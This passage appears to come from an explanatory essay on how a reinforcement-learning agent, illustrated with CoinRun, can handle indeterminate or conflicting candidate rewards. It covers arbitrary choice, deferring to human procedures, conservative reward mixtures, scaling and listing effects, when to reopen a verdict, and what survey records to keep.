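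The agent can also pick one candidate arbitrarily. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, argues that a rational agent facing an indeterminate case must choose at random how to resolve it, but that this choice then constrains later ones. The constraint keeps the agent from swapping its plan for a worse one. Suppose the agent can't compare taking the coin with running to the right end (B), and plans the quick route to the coin (A+). If it picks afresh each time, it could switch from A+ to B, and then from B to the slower route to the coin (A). Each switch looks permissible, but the final plan takes two seconds longer than the original.

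Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, rejects Williams's theory and denies that rationality imposes any basic requirements of consistency over time. A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because an agent that sticks to its earlier choices is easier to predict, and that is enough reason to build one.

Wang thinks an agent can choose arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but that doing so is often inappropriate for a choice like the one Sartre's student faced, between joining the Free French forces and caring for his mother. The agent could leave serious decisions to people. Wang warns that this would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could be dangerous, because such choices may come up constantly and leave no time to ask.

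People can avoid that problem by choosing a policy in advance. In a liver transplant study that Wang describes, Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded the deaths, transport distances and regional differences in access under each. They identified the policies that others beat on every count and left the choice among the rest to the policy community. For CoinRun, the designer could name the person or committee that will decide whether the agent should pursue the coin or the right end of the level, set a deadline, and specify what the agent does until then.

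Wang also considers letting the agent make the choice itself by changing its own objectives, as people sometimes do when they deliberate. Wang doubts that current systems can do this the way people can, and is unsure whether it would be worth the risk. It would also defeat the purpose of asking people.

The rules suit different diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Suitable rule | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
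|---|---|---|
| Plain ignorance | Ask more and avoid irreversible steps; at a deadline, maximise expected reward | The agent keeps asking a question that has no answer |
| Tie | Take whichever option is cheaper | A trivial saving decides something people could not compare |
| Incomparable options | Drop options that are worse on every view, then use a human procedure, or a consistent pick if little is at stake | People spend time on a choice that didn't matter |
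| Hidden context | Give each stable camp its own policy, or a share | A misreading gets a share |
| Nothing settles the case | Use a conservative mixture and set a date for review | The agent spends many levels on the wrong goal |

Expected reward works poorly for incomparable options because it needs a single scale. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites William MacAskill's point that expected value is likely to be undefined for anyone who gives some credence to a theory on which the possible outcomes are incomparable. The agent can still make some choices without a common scale. Suppose one door leads to the coin and another to the right end, and the agent has no idea which is which. If the left door saves two seconds whatever is behind it, the agent should take it, because it offers the same chance of each outcome as the other door and gets the agent there sooner.

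### Scales and lists

Mixtures depend on how the designer scales the rewards. The table shows how many of the 100 levels go to coins under the original rewards, when "right end" counts double, and when "right end" gives an extra point in every level regardless of what the agent does.

| Rule | Original rewards | "Right end" doubled | Extra point per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
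| Sum of logarithms | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Logarithms weighted 0.6 and 0.4 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Worst case | 50 | 66 or 67 | 100 |

If the mixture uses the logarithm of each reward, doubling a reward no longer affects the agent's choice, but adding the extra points still does. With those points, "right end" never scores below 100, so neglecting it barely lowers the mixture's value. No number of comparisons can fix this by showing where zero should be, because the Boltzmann formula uses only differences in reward.

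The usual reply is to put the candidate rewards on a common scale, for example by scoring each from 0 for the worst the agent can do to 1 for the best. This restores the original split. Armstrong says rescaling also stops an agent from putting most of its effort into whichever rewards are easiest to earn, but that every standard method introduces small distortions. The choice of scale is partly a value judgement, so people should make it openly.

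The result also depends on how the designer lists the candidates. "Keep moving right" and "get to the wall" both described the original CoinRun agent fairly well. If the designer lists them separately, the plain sum of logarithms counts the right-hand side twice and gives the coin only 33 levels. If the designer weights the logarithms and splits the 0.4 between the two versions, the coin keeps its 60 levels.

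Opposed candidate rewards are harder to handle. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan imagines one reward that always favours a high bank balance and another that favours a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Past that point the two rewards agree on nothing, so mixing them gives no useful compromise. Armstrong replies that if the person really wanted such a reversal, something they say or do should show it, and that without such evidence the agent should ignore the second reward. He accepts that conservative mixtures don't really work for strictly opposed values, and calls the idea "more a placeholder than a full method".

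In CoinRun, an agent that plans for the worst case would never take a coin if one candidate reward subtracted a point for each coin, however improbable that candidate was. Ignoring the least probable candidates helps. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that considers the worst case only among the world-models that cover, say, 95% of its belief, and sometimes defers to a mentor. Applied to rewards, this rule would drop the anti-coin candidate if its probability were 1%, and the split would return to 50 levels each.

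Mixing candidate rewards cannot make up for leaving out the one people wanted. If they wanted the character to avoid danger, having it pursue coins in some levels and the right end in others may help no one. Armstrong thinks missing candidates are probably the most important problem in the area.

### When to reopen a case

An agent that wrongly concludes that nothing settles a question will stop looking for the answer. After twenty people split 10–10, the agent put the probability of "indeterminate" at 98%, leaving a 2% chance that everyone shares a goal. If they do, splitting evenly loses half a point per level, so the expected loss over 10,000 levels is 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100 points. A second survey could be worth up to 100 points, even though the agent is nearly sure.

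The agent should therefore treat the verdict as provisional. A few more answers of the same kind rarely justify a change: nine more people in a row would have to pick clip A before a shared goal became more likely than not. Other developments should reopen the case at once:

- Someone finds a fault in the survey, such as swapped labels or a clip that ended too early.
- People learn a relevant fact that they didn't have when they answered.
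- Someone proposes a candidate reward that explains the answers better.
- The people with authority over the task make a decision, or those it affects object.
- The agent moves to a setting where the choice has different or larger consequences.

A new candidate reward can remove a conflict between existing ones. Armstrong imagines an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker, with one reward for making people happy and another for enforcing the law. If it realises that its programmers approve of both, it can use their approval to decide cases where the two conflict.

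A verdict can also become outdated because the world changes. Franklin and colleagues note that the definition of death, which has already changed once, might have to change again if doctors learned to repair brains. They recommend testing AI systems regularly, because their surroundings or abilities may change. Scheduled reviews of verdicts on reward questions would catch changes that nobody thought to report.

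### What to record

A reviewer can check a verdict only if the agent has kept the answers it was based on. If every "B" in the 10–10 split came from someone who saw the labels swapped, then all twenty people chose the coin. An agent that had stored only its verdict, "98% indeterminate", could not correct the mistake.

This is what a record might look like for the coin question, if 22 people took part and the agent asked them again a week later:

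| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "Which clip comes closer to what the player should do?", with both clips and their positions on screen |
| Answers allowed | "A", "B", "I can't see enough to judge", "skip" |
| Raw answers | 10 "A", 10 "B", each with a code for the person, the date and any reason given |
| Abstentions | 2 skips, no reason given |
| Control questions | 18 of 20 correct |
| Retest | 16 of 20 gave the same answer |
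| Assumptions | Candidates "coin" and "right end"; β = 2; independent errors |
| Diagnosis | Two stable camps, 47 to 1 over random choice |
| Action | Separate policies where people play alone; 50 levels each where they share |
| Review | In six months, or earlier if one of the conditions for reopening applies |

The entry for allowed answers shows the reviewer which answers people could not give. In this example nobody could answer "equally good", so some of the 20 may have picked a clip despite seeing no difference. The reviewer can use the assumptions and raw answers to repeat the calculation with a different β or an extra candidate.

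Asking people for their reasons is worth the extra effort because choices alone are ambiguous. Wang notes that someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it while deliberating. Chua and colleagues asked for a short written reason with every rating. Even from one sentence, such as "I thought we were meant to finish the level", a reviewer could see that the camps may have been answering different questions. If so, the agent should reword the question before it divides any levels between them.
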